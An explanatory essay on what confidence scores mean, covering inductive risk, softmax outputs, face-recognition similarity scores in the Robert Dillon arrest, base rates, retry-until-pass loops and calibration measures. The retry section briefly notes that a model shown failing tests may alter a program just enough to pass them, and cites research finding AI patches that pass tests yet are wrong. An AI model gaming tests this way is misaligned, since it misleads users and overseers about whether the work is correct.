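This argument seems the most useful one for a payment service. If the escrow service relied on its 98% base rate and paid every claim unchecked, sellers would get their money whether or not they sent anything. The 98% comes from a period when payment depended on a check, and it would probably fall once dishonest sellers noticed the change. Requiring a photo makes payment depend at least partly on what happened to the parcel. So someone who cares only about accuracy has reason to prefer individual evidence here, because the policy affects how many future claims are true.

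The same concern applies to the evidence behind a score. One classifier might give a claim 0.98 because the photo shows the parcel at the right door, and another because sellers from that postcode rarely cheat. The two scores may be equally accurate on average, but an honest seller in a postcode with many frauds can do nothing about a score based on postcode. The photo is not statistical evidence of this kind, even if its error rate has been measured. Smith points out that an eyewitness's testimony likewise remains testimony even if an expert attaches a probability to it.

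### Who decides how sure is sure enough?

None of these accounts settles how high the probability must be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that it depends on how serious a mistake would be. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

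Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgments as part of their work, whether or not they notice. He said it would be interesting to know what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they did not demand a higher one.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from the same concern. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The probability that the batch is safe might be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so the laboratory cannot serve both by simply accepting or rejecting the hypothesis that the batch is safe. Jeffrey thought it should report the probability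 and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

Jeffrey also showed how people can act without accepting anything. Suppose a skater thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake will hold, and that falling in would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good. Weighting each result by its odds gives a positive sum, 4 − 1 = 3, so the skater should try. If falling in were ten times as bad, the sum would be 4 − 10 = −6, and the skater should stay off. In both cases, the skater can decide without settling whether the ice is thick enough.

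Rudner had already answered the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 99% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without a degree of confirmation.

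Jeffrey's reply works well for private opinions but less well for published numbers. A person can be 99% confident of something without first accepting a statement about their own confidence. But before an escrow service displays "99%", its developers must decide that their records of past deliveries are reliable and that they have tested the classifier enough. How much testing is enough depends partly on what people will do with the number, so Rudner is right that publishing a probability involves a judgment about the harm of error. Jeffrey's proposal still has an advantage, because readers who receive the number can judge the harm of error in their own case.

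### "Verified" or "99%"?

When the escrow service replaces "99%" with "verified", its readers can no longer see how much doubt remains. A delivery with a score of 0.91 looks the same as one with a score of 0.999, though if the scores are true probabilities, the first is 90 times as likely to be missing. A seller's bank might accept a 9% risk on a $20 mug and refuse it on a $20,000 watch, but it cannot make that choice if it sees only "verified". Removing the score also makes it harder to take new evidence into account. If the buyer reports an empty doorstep, the bank has no probability to lower, only two conflicting statements and no indication of how strong the first one was.

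Saying "I know" also encourages people to rely on the claim. Thomson imagines that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred tells him, "I know you are going to lose", and advises him to throw them away. Without his tickets, Bert would have to wait six months for any prize. Alfred's only reason is that Bert has a 95% chance of losing. Thomson thinks Bert can complain about this even if he does lose, because he already knew the odds and took "I know" to mean that Alfred had better information. Saying "it is highly probable" would not have encouraged the same reliance.

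"Delivery verified" is closer to "I know" than to "it is highly probable". A buyer who is away from home may see it and let the deadline for a dispute pass. If the service had only a high score, it assured the buyer more strongly than its evidence justified, even if the parcel is there. Thomson adds that people need to be surer before saying "I know" when the listener has more to lose. Someone who put chicken in the fridge this morning can say it is still there if the listener just wants a snack, but should get up and look if something terrible depends on it.

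Giving only a number, such as "99%", avoids this problem, but someone still has to turn it into a yes or a no. The buyer and the seller may want different thresholds, since the buyer loses from a wrong payment and the seller from a wrong refusal, and the number is no help in deciding whose loss should count for more. Readers also can't tell from the number whether the service examined this parcel or relied on how often other sellers tell the truth.

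Jeffrey also mentioned that the scientist could decide separately for each use of a hypothesis. The escrow service could do this by publishing the probability with a verdict that names its purpose, such as "delivery photo and location verified for payments up to $200". The seller's bank could then rely on the verdict for the mug and ask for more evidence about the watch.

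## What does the number attached to an output measure?

The escrow service can publish a probability only if it has one. Its classifier produces a number between 0 and 1, but so do many calculations that don't estimate a probability, and software often labels both kinds of number "confidence". Some of the numbers with this label are probabilities of a different event from the one the reader has in mind.

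### Softmax outputs

A classifier that chooses among several options first computes a raw score for each, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the escrow service uses a classifier that sorts doorstep photos into three groups, and one photo gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0.

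| Option | Raw score z | e^z | Softmax output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parcel on the doorstep | 4 | 54.60 | 93.6% |
| Empty doorstep | 1 | 2.72 | 4.7% |
| Parcel in someone's hands | 0 | 1.00 | 1.7% |
| Total | | 58.32 | 100% |

The small delivery classifier's formula, s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), is the same calculation applied to two options with raw scores z and 0.

The outputs sum to 1 even when none of the options is right, because the program exponentiates the raw scores and divides each result by their total. If a courier uploads a picture of his own shoes and the raw scores happen to be 4 for "parcel" and 1 and 0 for the other two options, the program labels the shoes a parcel with 93.6% "confidence".

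Softmax outputs depend only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give exactly the same outputs as 4, 1 and 0, because subtracting 10 from every score divides every e^z by the same amount. So if an unfamiliar photo got low raw scores for every option, no one could tell from the softmax outputs. Doubling 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 widens the differences and raises the first output to 99.7%, although the ranking stays the same.

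Training still gives some reason to hope that a softmax output is close to a probability. Suppose 80% of past claims with certain inputs were real deliveries. If the classifier gives every such claim a score of 0.95, the average cross-entropy penalty is 0.64. A score of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.59, and a score of 0.8 gives the lowest possible penalty, 0.50. Training therefore pushes scores towards the frequencies in the training cases, provided the classifier is flexible enough and has plenty of data. Reading 93.6% as a probability also requires knowing that one of the options is right, that new photos resemble the old ones and that the outputs are calibrated.

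### A real probability of the wrong event

Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, measured what happens when a softmax output is used as the chance of success. In the experiment, a small program called the controller sets up an AI agent before each task. It picks a prompt style, a step limit and four other settings, for a total of 729 possible combinations. The language model inside the agent never changes. Paul used the softmax output for the chosen combination as the controller's confidence.

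Mean confidence over 240 tasks was 0.14%. The agent succeeded in 64% of tasks when the controller learned by one method and 58% when it learned by another.

The controller had processed too few tasks to learn which combinations were better, so it scored all 729 almost equally, giving each about 1/729, or 0.14%. For one of the two learning methods, this number is the probability that the controller picks that combination. It is not the probability that the task succeeds. Many combinations may work well for the same task, but the softmax divides a total of 1 among all 729, so a combination that works can still get a low number.

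Paul was interested in a rule that sends a task to a person when confidence is low. With this number, the rule would send nearly every task, including the majority that succeed. Paul suggests rescaling the number or using the gap between the estimated values of the two best options, but has tested neither. The meaning of a fixed threshold also depends on how many options there are, because the highest output can't be below 33% with three options but can be as low as 0.14% with 729.

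### Similarity scores and the arrest of Robert Dillon

In December 2023, a police investigator in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, noted that a face-recognition program had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The American Civil Liberties Union supports Dillon's lawsuit against the police. Its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives only his side of the case, but it quotes the 93% from the investigator's notes and the arrest warrant.

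The police were looking for a man who had tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage as it played on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had the images run through a face-recognition program and emailed the result to the investigator, Scott O'Connell.

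O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he lived in Fort Myers, had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell later asked for licence plate records, and no plate reader in the county had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around the date of the incident. The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer, though Dillon lived 300 miles away. She picked Dillon's photo from a set of six and wrote that she was 100% sure. The ACLU alleges that the warrant application included the 93% and the manager's choice but left out Dillon's denial, the distance and the plate records. A deputy arrested Dillon at home in August 2024, and he spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later.

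A face-recognition program converts each photo into a list of numbers, called a template, and measures how close two templates are. A common measure is cosine similarity, which scales each list so that the squares of its entries sum to 1, then multiplies the corresponding entries of the two lists and adds up the products. The templates (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Real templates have many more entries.

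Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. A developer who wants percentages can rescale it so that −1 becomes 0% and 1 becomes 100%, and a similarity of 0.86 is then displayed as "93%". The percent sign comes from the developer's choice of units, and another developer might show the same comparison on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

The similarity score is not a probability. Two different people in the database can both score 93% against the same surveillance image, but they cannot each have a 93% chance of being the man in it, because the chances would add up to 186%. Both can get that score because the program compares one pair of photos at a time, and nothing makes the scores add up to 100%.

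Large databases make such lookalikes likely. FACES, a system that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across Florida, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. The ACLU of Florida's original *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named FACES as the system behind the match, but the amended complaint does not identify the system. Even if only one in a million photos of other people would score 93% or more against a given image, a search of 38.5 million photos would find about 38 that did. If the man in the footage was not in the database, all of them would be wrong. The ACLU alleges that the sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many candidates the search had returned or how the others had scored.

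The police agencies involved have mostly blamed each other or the officer. The Jacksonville Beach police said the State Attorney's Office alone decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. T.K. Waters, the sheriff of Jacksonville, said he would probably "kick you out of my office" if an investigator offered a face-recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. *Man sues law enforcement* (Hipos and Yu, 2026) reports that both agencies said they were unable to comment on Dillon's lawsuit.

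The Pinellas office, a defendant in the original lawsuit, replied that results are "never 'matches'" and that its training makes clear they are only leads. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* quotes the office's description of the case as "a people problem". This is partly right, since O'Connell had good evidence against the match and the Jacksonville Beach police's own written policy called such results investigative leads. But such a policy doesn't explain what 93% means, and the words "93% match" encourage the wrong reading. The same confusion appears in a second Jacksonville case, in which Jalil Richardson spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. A local news report on him, *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest*, describes the match as having "85 percent accuracy", but accuracy has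 to be measured over many verdicts, so a single comparison of two photos can't supply it.

### Likelihood ratios

To use a similarity score as evidence, one has to know how often such a score occurs when two photos show the same person and how often it occurs when they don't. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the outcome holds) / P(evidence, if it does not)

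Suppose that, with surveillance images of this quality, 60% of comparisons between photos of the same person score 93% or more, compared with one in a million comparisons between different people. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.000001 = 600,000, which means that a score this high is 600,000 times as likely if the photos show the same person as if they show different people. That is strong evidence, yet the search described above would still return about 38 strangers. People often misread the ratio as meaning that the two photos are 600,000 times as likely to show the same person as different people, but calculating those odds also requires the base rate.

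The escrow check also has likelihood ratios. It passes 99% of true claims and 5% of false ones, so a "yes" has a ratio of 0.99 / 0.05, or about 20. A "no" has a ratio of 0.01 / 0.95, or about 1/95, so it is stronger evidence against delivery than a "yes" is for it. A verdict with a ratio of 1 would give no evidence either way.

A likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the two measurements it is calculated from. A ratio measured on well-lit passport photos would not apply to a phone picture of a screen. The lower figure, the rate of matches between different people, is especially hard to measure, because confirming a rate of one in a million takes millions of comparisons.

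### Three numbers from one language model

Suppose the escrow service replaces its classifier with a language model and asks it whether a photo shows a parcel at the buyer's door. The service could get three different numbers for the same photo.

| Number | Hypothetical value | How the service gets it |
|---|---:|---|
| Probability of the model's own words | 55% | It reads the softmax output for the word "Yes" |
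| Stated percentage | 95% | It asks the model how sure it is |
| Agreement | 90% | It asks the question ten times, and nine answers are positive |

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The program usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The 55% is therefore the probability that the model begins its answer with "Yes". Suppose it begins with "Delivered" 25% of the time and with "No" the other 20%. The probability of a positive answer is then 80%, because "Yes" and "Delivered" both express it.

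For a longer answer, the program multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If a sentence has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 95%, the whole sentence has a probability of 36%. Some software reports the average per token instead, which is 95% for the same sentence. Neither figure is the chance that the sentence is true, because a false statement that appears often in the training text can have a high probability. The service can reduce the effect of wording by allowing only "yes" and "no" as answers, but it would still need to compare the resulting probabilities with what happened to real parcels.

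When the model answers "95%", it produces those characters in the same way as any other words. It doesn't look up the 55% and copy it out, so the two numbers can differ widely. A stated percentage has the advantage that it can be about the delivery itself, however the model words its answer. The restaurant manager's "100%" was also a stated percentage. For both the manager and the model, the only way to find out how reliable such statements are is to collect many of them and count how many were right. Researchers have done this for language models, with mixed results.

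Agreement is an estimate of how often the model gives a certain answer. If the true share of positive answers is 80%, nine positive answers out of ten is an ordinary result. The service has to group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Yes" and "Delivered", and leave some randomness in the model's choice of words. If the program always takes the most probable token, all ten answers will normally be identical, so 100% agreement is uninformative.

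Measuring agreement among a model's repeated answers can show that they are inconsistent, but it can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. If a courier uploads an AI-generated photo that the model can't distinguish from a real one, all ten answers may be positive. Similarly, running the Miller–Rabin test twenty times with the same base a gives the same result each time.

### Confidence intervals

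A statistical confidence interval is a range computed from a sample to estimate an unknown quantity, such as an error rate. Despite its name, it has little to do with any of these scores.

Suppose staff at the escrow service find 200 past claims that were false, ten of which the check had passed. The estimated false acceptance rate is 5%, but another 200 false claims would probably have given a slightly different figure. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.4% to 9%. The 95% describes the method. If many people drew samples like this one and calculated intervals the same way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% is not the chance that a particular parcel arrived or that a particular verdict is right.

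The nine positive answers out of ten also have an interval, from about 55% to 99.7%. It estimates how often the model would answer positively if the service kept asking about the same photo. The parcel may be missing even if the model would answer positively every time.

The width of an interval depends largely on how much data went into it. If the check had passed 100 of 2,000 false claims, the estimate would still be 5%, but the interval would narrow to about 4% to 6%, even though the classifier and its scores would be the same.

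## How often is a "verified" verdict wrong?

In the escrow example, 100 of the 97,120 deliveries marked "verified" had not arrived, so about 0.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Even with the same classifier, that share can change a great deal depending on the threshold, how many of the submitted claims are false, and whether people can try again after a rejection.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the service had tried five thresholds on the same 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are false.

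| Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Honest deliveries rejected | Wrong payments |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 30% | 98 | 600 |
| 0.8 | 99.6% | 12% | 392 | 240 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 5% | 980 | 100 |
| 0.97 | 95% | 2% | 4,900 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 0.5% | 19,600 | 10 |

Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 prevents 90 wrong payments but holds up another 18,620 honest deliveries. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the service would need a better classifier or better evidence.

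An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off for every threshold. The developers lower the threshold in small steps from 1 to 0, and at each step they plot the share of false claims accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of true claims accepted on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the service accepts nothing, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything. Random scores would give a straight diagonal line. The escrow classifier's curve climbs almost to the top near the left edge, because at the threshold where the classifier accepts 5% of false claims, it accepts 99% of true ones.

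The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking, and people often use it to measure discrimination.

A pair of error rates measured at one threshold is a single point on such a curve. For instance, Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports that in a test by NIST, the US standards agency, a vendor's system missed 0.03% of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. The miss rate would mean little without the false positive rate, since a system can avoid all misses by accepting everyone. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, guidance for British police on face recognition, warns forces and vendors not to focus too much on maximising the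 share of wanted people recognised, because this may raise the false alert rate too far.

An ROC curve depends only on how the classifier ranks claims, so it can't show whether 90% of the claims with a score of 0.9 are true. It also leaves out the base rate, because its axes are the shares of true and of false claims that are marked "verified". Two services with the same curve and threshold can therefore differ widely in the share of their payments that are wrong.

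### The base rate

Write b for the base rate, a for the false acceptance rate and r for the false rejection rate. True claims that pass make up (1 − r)b of all claims, and false claims that pass make up a(1 − b), so:

false discovery rate = a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + (1 − r)b]

This is Bayes' rule applied to verdicts. With b = 0.98, a = 0.05 and r = 0.01, it gives 0.001 / 0.9712, or 0.10%.

Now suppose fraudsters discover the service and the share of false claims rises from 2% to 20%. Of 100,000 claims, 80,000 are true and 79,200 of those pass. The other 20,000 are false and 1,000 of those pass. The false discovery rate is now 1,000 / 80,200, or 1.25%. That is twelve times what it was, though the check's error rates haven't changed. If half of all claims were false, the false discovery rate would be 4.8%, and if 90% were false, it would be 31%.

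The service could notice such a change in its own log, because the share of claims that pass falls from 97.1% to 80.2%. If the two error rates have stayed the same, the base rate is (share passed − a) / (1 − r − a), which here is (0.802 − 0.05) / 0.94, or 80%. The estimate fails if the new fraudsters also make better fakes, because a would then be higher than 5% and nobody would have measured its new value.

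Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. The odds after a check equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio of the result. Before the check, the odds that a parcel has arrived are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. A yes has a likelihood ratio of 19.8, so it raises the odds to 970 to 1. When 20% of claims are false, the odds start at 4 to 1 and a yes raises them only to 79 to 1.

Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 to 1 raises them to 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 1 to 100, so the claim has about a 1% chance of being true. Prior odds this low are normal when a program looks for one person among a million.

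### Searching a large database

A search like the one that led to Robert Dillon's arrest can return dozens of strangers because the program compares the face with every record. With N records and a probability p that two different people match, the expected number of false matches is N × p. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a face recognition vendor, says NIST's largest face-search test has a database of 12 million identities. At that size, a p of one in a million would give about 12 false matches per search.

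For this reason, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) defines its false positive and miss rates as functions of the threshold and the number of people in the database. A false positive rate measured on a small database doesn't apply to a large one. An operator whose database grows can raise the threshold to limit false positives, but will then miss more of the people the search is meant to find.

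London's Metropolitan Police uses street cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people it is looking for, and officers get an alert when a score reaches 0.64. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 178 deployments from January to June, in which the cameras scanned about 3.0 million faces. Most watchlists held 17,000 to 18,000 people, so the system made roughly 50 billion comparisons. A false alert rate of one in a million would have produced about 50,000 false alerts, but the police recorded ten, or about one for every five billion comparisons.

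Those ten were among 1,674 alerts, so about 0.6% of alerts were false. A reader who mistook the 0.64 threshold for a probability would have expected far more false alerts.

The Metropolitan Police prefers to cite false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. Its report *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives an "exceptionally low false alert rate of just 0.0003%" for the year to September 2025, or ten false alerts among more than three million faces. This is close to a false acceptance rate, since almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist. Someone officers have just stopped would want to know what share of alerts are false. According to South East Londoner, deployment records put that share at 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. The outlet also reports that 80% of the false alerts in the 2025 review involved Black people. Ten alerts are too few to measure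 a difference between groups well, and the Met says independent tests found consistent performance, but an average error rate can hide such a difference.

Two other London trials show how little we can learn about alerts from the Met's preferred figure. In Croydon, the Met used fixed cameras for six months. In February 2026, the British Transport Police began scanning faces at railway stations. They use an algorithm that a national laboratory tested for the Met, and they chose a setting meant to minimise false positives.

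| | Croydon | Railway stations, to September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faces scanned | More than 470,000 | More than 500,000 |
| False alerts | 1 | 1 |
| Arrests | 173 | 0 |

The Croydon figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, and the railway figures come from Liang (2026), *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The false alert rate per face was about the same in Croydon and in the railway trial, but both rates are very uncertain because each is based on one false alert. The 95% confidence interval for the railway trial runs from about one in 20 million faces to one in 90,000.

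In Croydon, fewer than 1% of alerts were false if each arrest followed a correct one. On the railway, the only alert up to late June was false. The police had scanned over 330,000 faces by then, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. That is a false alert rate of about 0.0003% per face scanned, the same rate the Met advertised as "exceptionally low".

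A low base rate probably explains most of the difference. The railway police told EC1 Echo (*Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout*) that they had deliberately set a high bar for putting offenders on the watchlist, so few people on it may have walked past. The cameras may also have missed some who did. Operational figures don't include these misses, because nobody records a wanted person whom the system failed to detect. The College of Policing says a force can measure misses only by adding known people, such as its own staff, to a test watchlist and counting how often the system recognises them as they walk by.

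### Retrying until the check passes

Software that uses AI models often requests an answer from a model, checks it and tries again if it fails. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a programming task work, and the check passes 95% of working attempts and 5% of broken ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 95 working ones and 45 broken ones pass, so an accepted attempt works with probability 95 / 140, or 68%. If only 1% of attempts work, the figure is 9.5 / 59, or 16%.

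Allowing a thousand attempts instead of one doesn't change the share of accepted results that work, but it makes it almost certain that the software will accept something. When 1% of attempts work, a single attempt has a 5% chance of producing a broken result that passes the check. It has a 94% chance of failing the check, and then the user knows there is no result. If the software retries until something passes, which takes 17 attempts on average, the user has an 84% chance of getting a broken result.

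A courier can exploit the same effect. With a false acceptance rate of 5%, a courier who hasn't made the delivery but can upload 20 different photos has a 64% chance that at least one passes. The service could limit the number of uploads or count failed attempts as evidence against the claim.

These calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of working, whatever happened before. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes results from retries less reliable. Suppose 20% of attempts work on half of the tasks and none work on the other half. The average is still 10%, and a result that passes on the first attempt still works 68% of the time. But after ten failures, most of the remaining tasks are impossible, and a result that passes on the eleventh attempt works only 30% of the time. If the software keeps going until every task has a result that passes, 41% of the results work.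 A model that sees why each attempt failed may correct real mistakes, but it may instead change the program just enough to pass the test.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models retry short programming problems until a program passed the tests, using two collections of problems whose tests don't cover every case. They argue that imperfect tests limit the accuracy of this method, however much computing power it uses. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed, so no number of attempts would let them match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

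Models have improved a great deal since 2024, which raises the share of attempts that work, but the cap also depends on the check. In the example where 10% of attempts work, if the check passed 0.5% of broken attempts instead of 5%, the share of accepted results that work would rise from 68% to 95%.

### Software patches that pass their tests

The 5% in these examples is invented. The corresponding figure for real software tests is hard to measure because someone has to find out which of the passing programs are wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) did this for SWE-bench, a collection of real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source projects. An AI tool writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and SWE-bench counts the issue as solved if the patch passes a set of tests.

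The researchers built a program, PatchDiff, that searches for inputs on which an AI tool's patch behaves differently from the one the project's own developers wrote. A difference makes a patch suspicious but not necessarily wrong, since a bug may have more than one acceptable fix. They examined 77 of the suspicious patches (30%) by hand and found that 22 were incorrect. Extending that share to the rest, and adding wrong patches they had found by other means, they estimated that 11% of the patches that passed were wrong. The tools' published success rates were too high by 6.4 percentage points on average.

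SWE-bench doesn't run every test that a project's developers have written. Running them all would have caught only 11 of the 22 incorrect patches. The other 11 still passed, in some cases because the tests never ran the code that contained the bug.

The 11% is an estimated false discovery rate for the tools of early 2025, and it depends on how good the tools were as well as on the tests. A weaker tool would submit more broken patches to the same tests, so a larger share of its passing patches would probably be wrong. The share should be smaller for stronger tools, unless the tests are especially bad at catching the mistakes they still make.

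### When the verdict is no

In the original escrow example, the check rejected 2,880 claims, but 980 of those parcels (34%) had arrived. A rejection therefore doesn't show that a parcel is missing. The accurate label for these claims is "not verified", because "verified false" would be wrong for about a third of them.

Whether a pass or a fail is more reliable depends on the check. A number that fails the Miller–Rabin test is certainly composite, while a number that passes is only very probably prime. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI method for checking solutions to problems such as those in math competitions. It splits a solution into pieces, looks for errors in each piece and then checks each suspected error separately with 16 votes. An error that survives these votes is good evidence that the solution is wrong. If OSVerify finds no error,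 the solution may be right, or the method may have missed an error.

The escrow service could separate doubtful claims from probably false ones by using two thresholds. Suppose it pays when a claim scores 0.9 or higher, rejects claims below 0.5 and reports the rest as "undetermined". With the figures from the threshold table, the 100,000 claims divide as follows.

| Verdict | Parcel arrived | Parcel did not arrive | Share that arrived |
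|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verified | 97,020 | 100 | 99.9% |
| Undetermined | 882 | 500 | 64% |
| Rejected | 98 | 1,400 | 7% |

The honest courier among tall buildings, whose claim scored 0.83, now gets "undetermined". A check that didn't run should also get this verdict. If a broken camera uploads a black frame, and cameras break equally often on true and false deliveries, the frame has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance that the parcel arrived is still 98%. A program that can only return yes or no would probably treat the claim as a failure.

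A third verdict, "undetermined", is worth having when wrongly rejecting a claim does serious harm and there is a useful alternative to paying or refusing. Circle's current sample application refunds the client after a failed evaluation, which in effect treats "not verified" as "verified false". If the escrow service did the same and refunds were final, 980 honest sellers would lose their money under the single threshold, compared with 98 under the two thresholds. However, the two thresholds would leave staff with 1,382 undetermined claims to investigate. If a refusal only holds the money until somebody investigates, "not verified" already serves the same purpose as "undetermined", provided that nobody mistakes it for a finding of fraud.

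A system can make its error rates look better by returning "undetermined" for every hard case, so its published results should include how often it returns that verdict. Here the rate is 1.4% of claims. How doubtful cases are counted also affects the London figures. The Met's record for the first half of 2026 lists about 29 alerts as "true alerts unconfirmed". If all of them were false, the share of false alerts would be 2.3% instead of 0.6%.

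Staff who receive an undetermined claim shouldn't simply ask the courier for another photo, because a retry would give the couriers behind the 500 false claims another chance to pass. Calling the buyer would give the service evidence that the courier doesn't control.

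## When is a confidence score calibrated?

The escrow service's error rates describe its verdicts. They don't tell a buyer whether a claim with a score of 0.93 has a 93% chance of being true, which depends on whether the scores are calibrated. A system's scores are calibrated if, among all the cases that get a given score, the outcome holds in that same share of them:

P(outcome holds | score = s) = s, for every score s that the system gives

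When a classifier chooses among many labels, researchers usually test the calibration of only its top label. Among photos whose top label gets a score of 80%, that label should be right 80% of the time.

Calibration describes a system over many cases, so nobody can tell from one parcel whether its score was calibrated. Two calibrated systems can also give different probabilities for the same event. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that one calibrated forecast may put the chance of rain at 60% and another at 30% for the same day. Both can be calibrated because the set of days the first forecast rates at 60% differs from the set the second rates at 30%.

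### Reliability diagrams

Testing calibration means collecting cases with known outcomes and comparing those outcomes with the scores. Exact scores rarely repeat often enough for this, so researchers group similar scores into bins. The escrow service's figures for the five thresholds it tried are enough for a rough test. Subtracting each row of that table from the one before it gives the number of true and false claims in each range of scores.

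| Score | Claims | Share of parcels that arrived |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.99 or higher | 78,410 | 99.99% |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 14,730 | 99.8% |
| 0.9 to 0.97 | 3,980 | 98.5% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 728 | 81% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 654 | 45% |
| Below 0.5 | 1,498 | 7% |

A reliability diagram plots one point for each bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of cases in which the outcome occurred on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

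The escrow classifier is overconfident in one score range and underconfident in another. Only 45% of parcels with scores from 0.5 to 0.8 arrived, so the point for that range is below the diagonal. The point for scores from 0.9 to 0.97 is above the diagonal because 98.5% of those parcels arrived. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that such a diagram does not show how many cases each point represents. In the escrow classifier's diagram, one point represents 654 claims and another represents 78,410.

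### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |share that held − average score|

If a system gives 1,000 outputs a score of 90% and 840 of them are right, the gap between score and accuracy is 0.06. If it gives another 1,000 outputs a score of 70% and 700 are right, the gap is 0. Each bin holds half of the outputs, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.03. Some researchers also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.06.

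The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so an ECE of 0.03 could come from overconfidence or underconfidence. The difference matters to a payment service, which loses money mainly from overconfidence.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a different measure for weather forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the average of (s − y)², where s is the confidence score and y is 1 if the outcome held and 0 if it did not. A lower Brier score is better. A correct output scored 90% adds 0.01 to the total, and an incorrect one adds 0.81. For the 2,000 outputs above, the Brier score is 0.174.

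It splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the scores and the observed shares. Here it is 0.5 × 0.06² = 0.0018. Despite the name, a lower value is better.
- Resolution measures how far the observed shares in the groups differ from the overall share. Overall, 77% of the outputs are right, compared with 84% in one group and 70% in the other, so the resolution is 0.07² = 0.0049. Higher is better.
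- Uncertainty depends only on the overall share. It is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.1771, which is also the Brier score of a system that gives every output 77%.

The sum is 0.0018 − 0.0049 + 0.1771 = 0.174. If the developers replaced the score of 90% with 84%, reliability would fall to zero and the other two parts would stay the same.

The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If someone believes that an event has probability p and states s, the penalty they expect is

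p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

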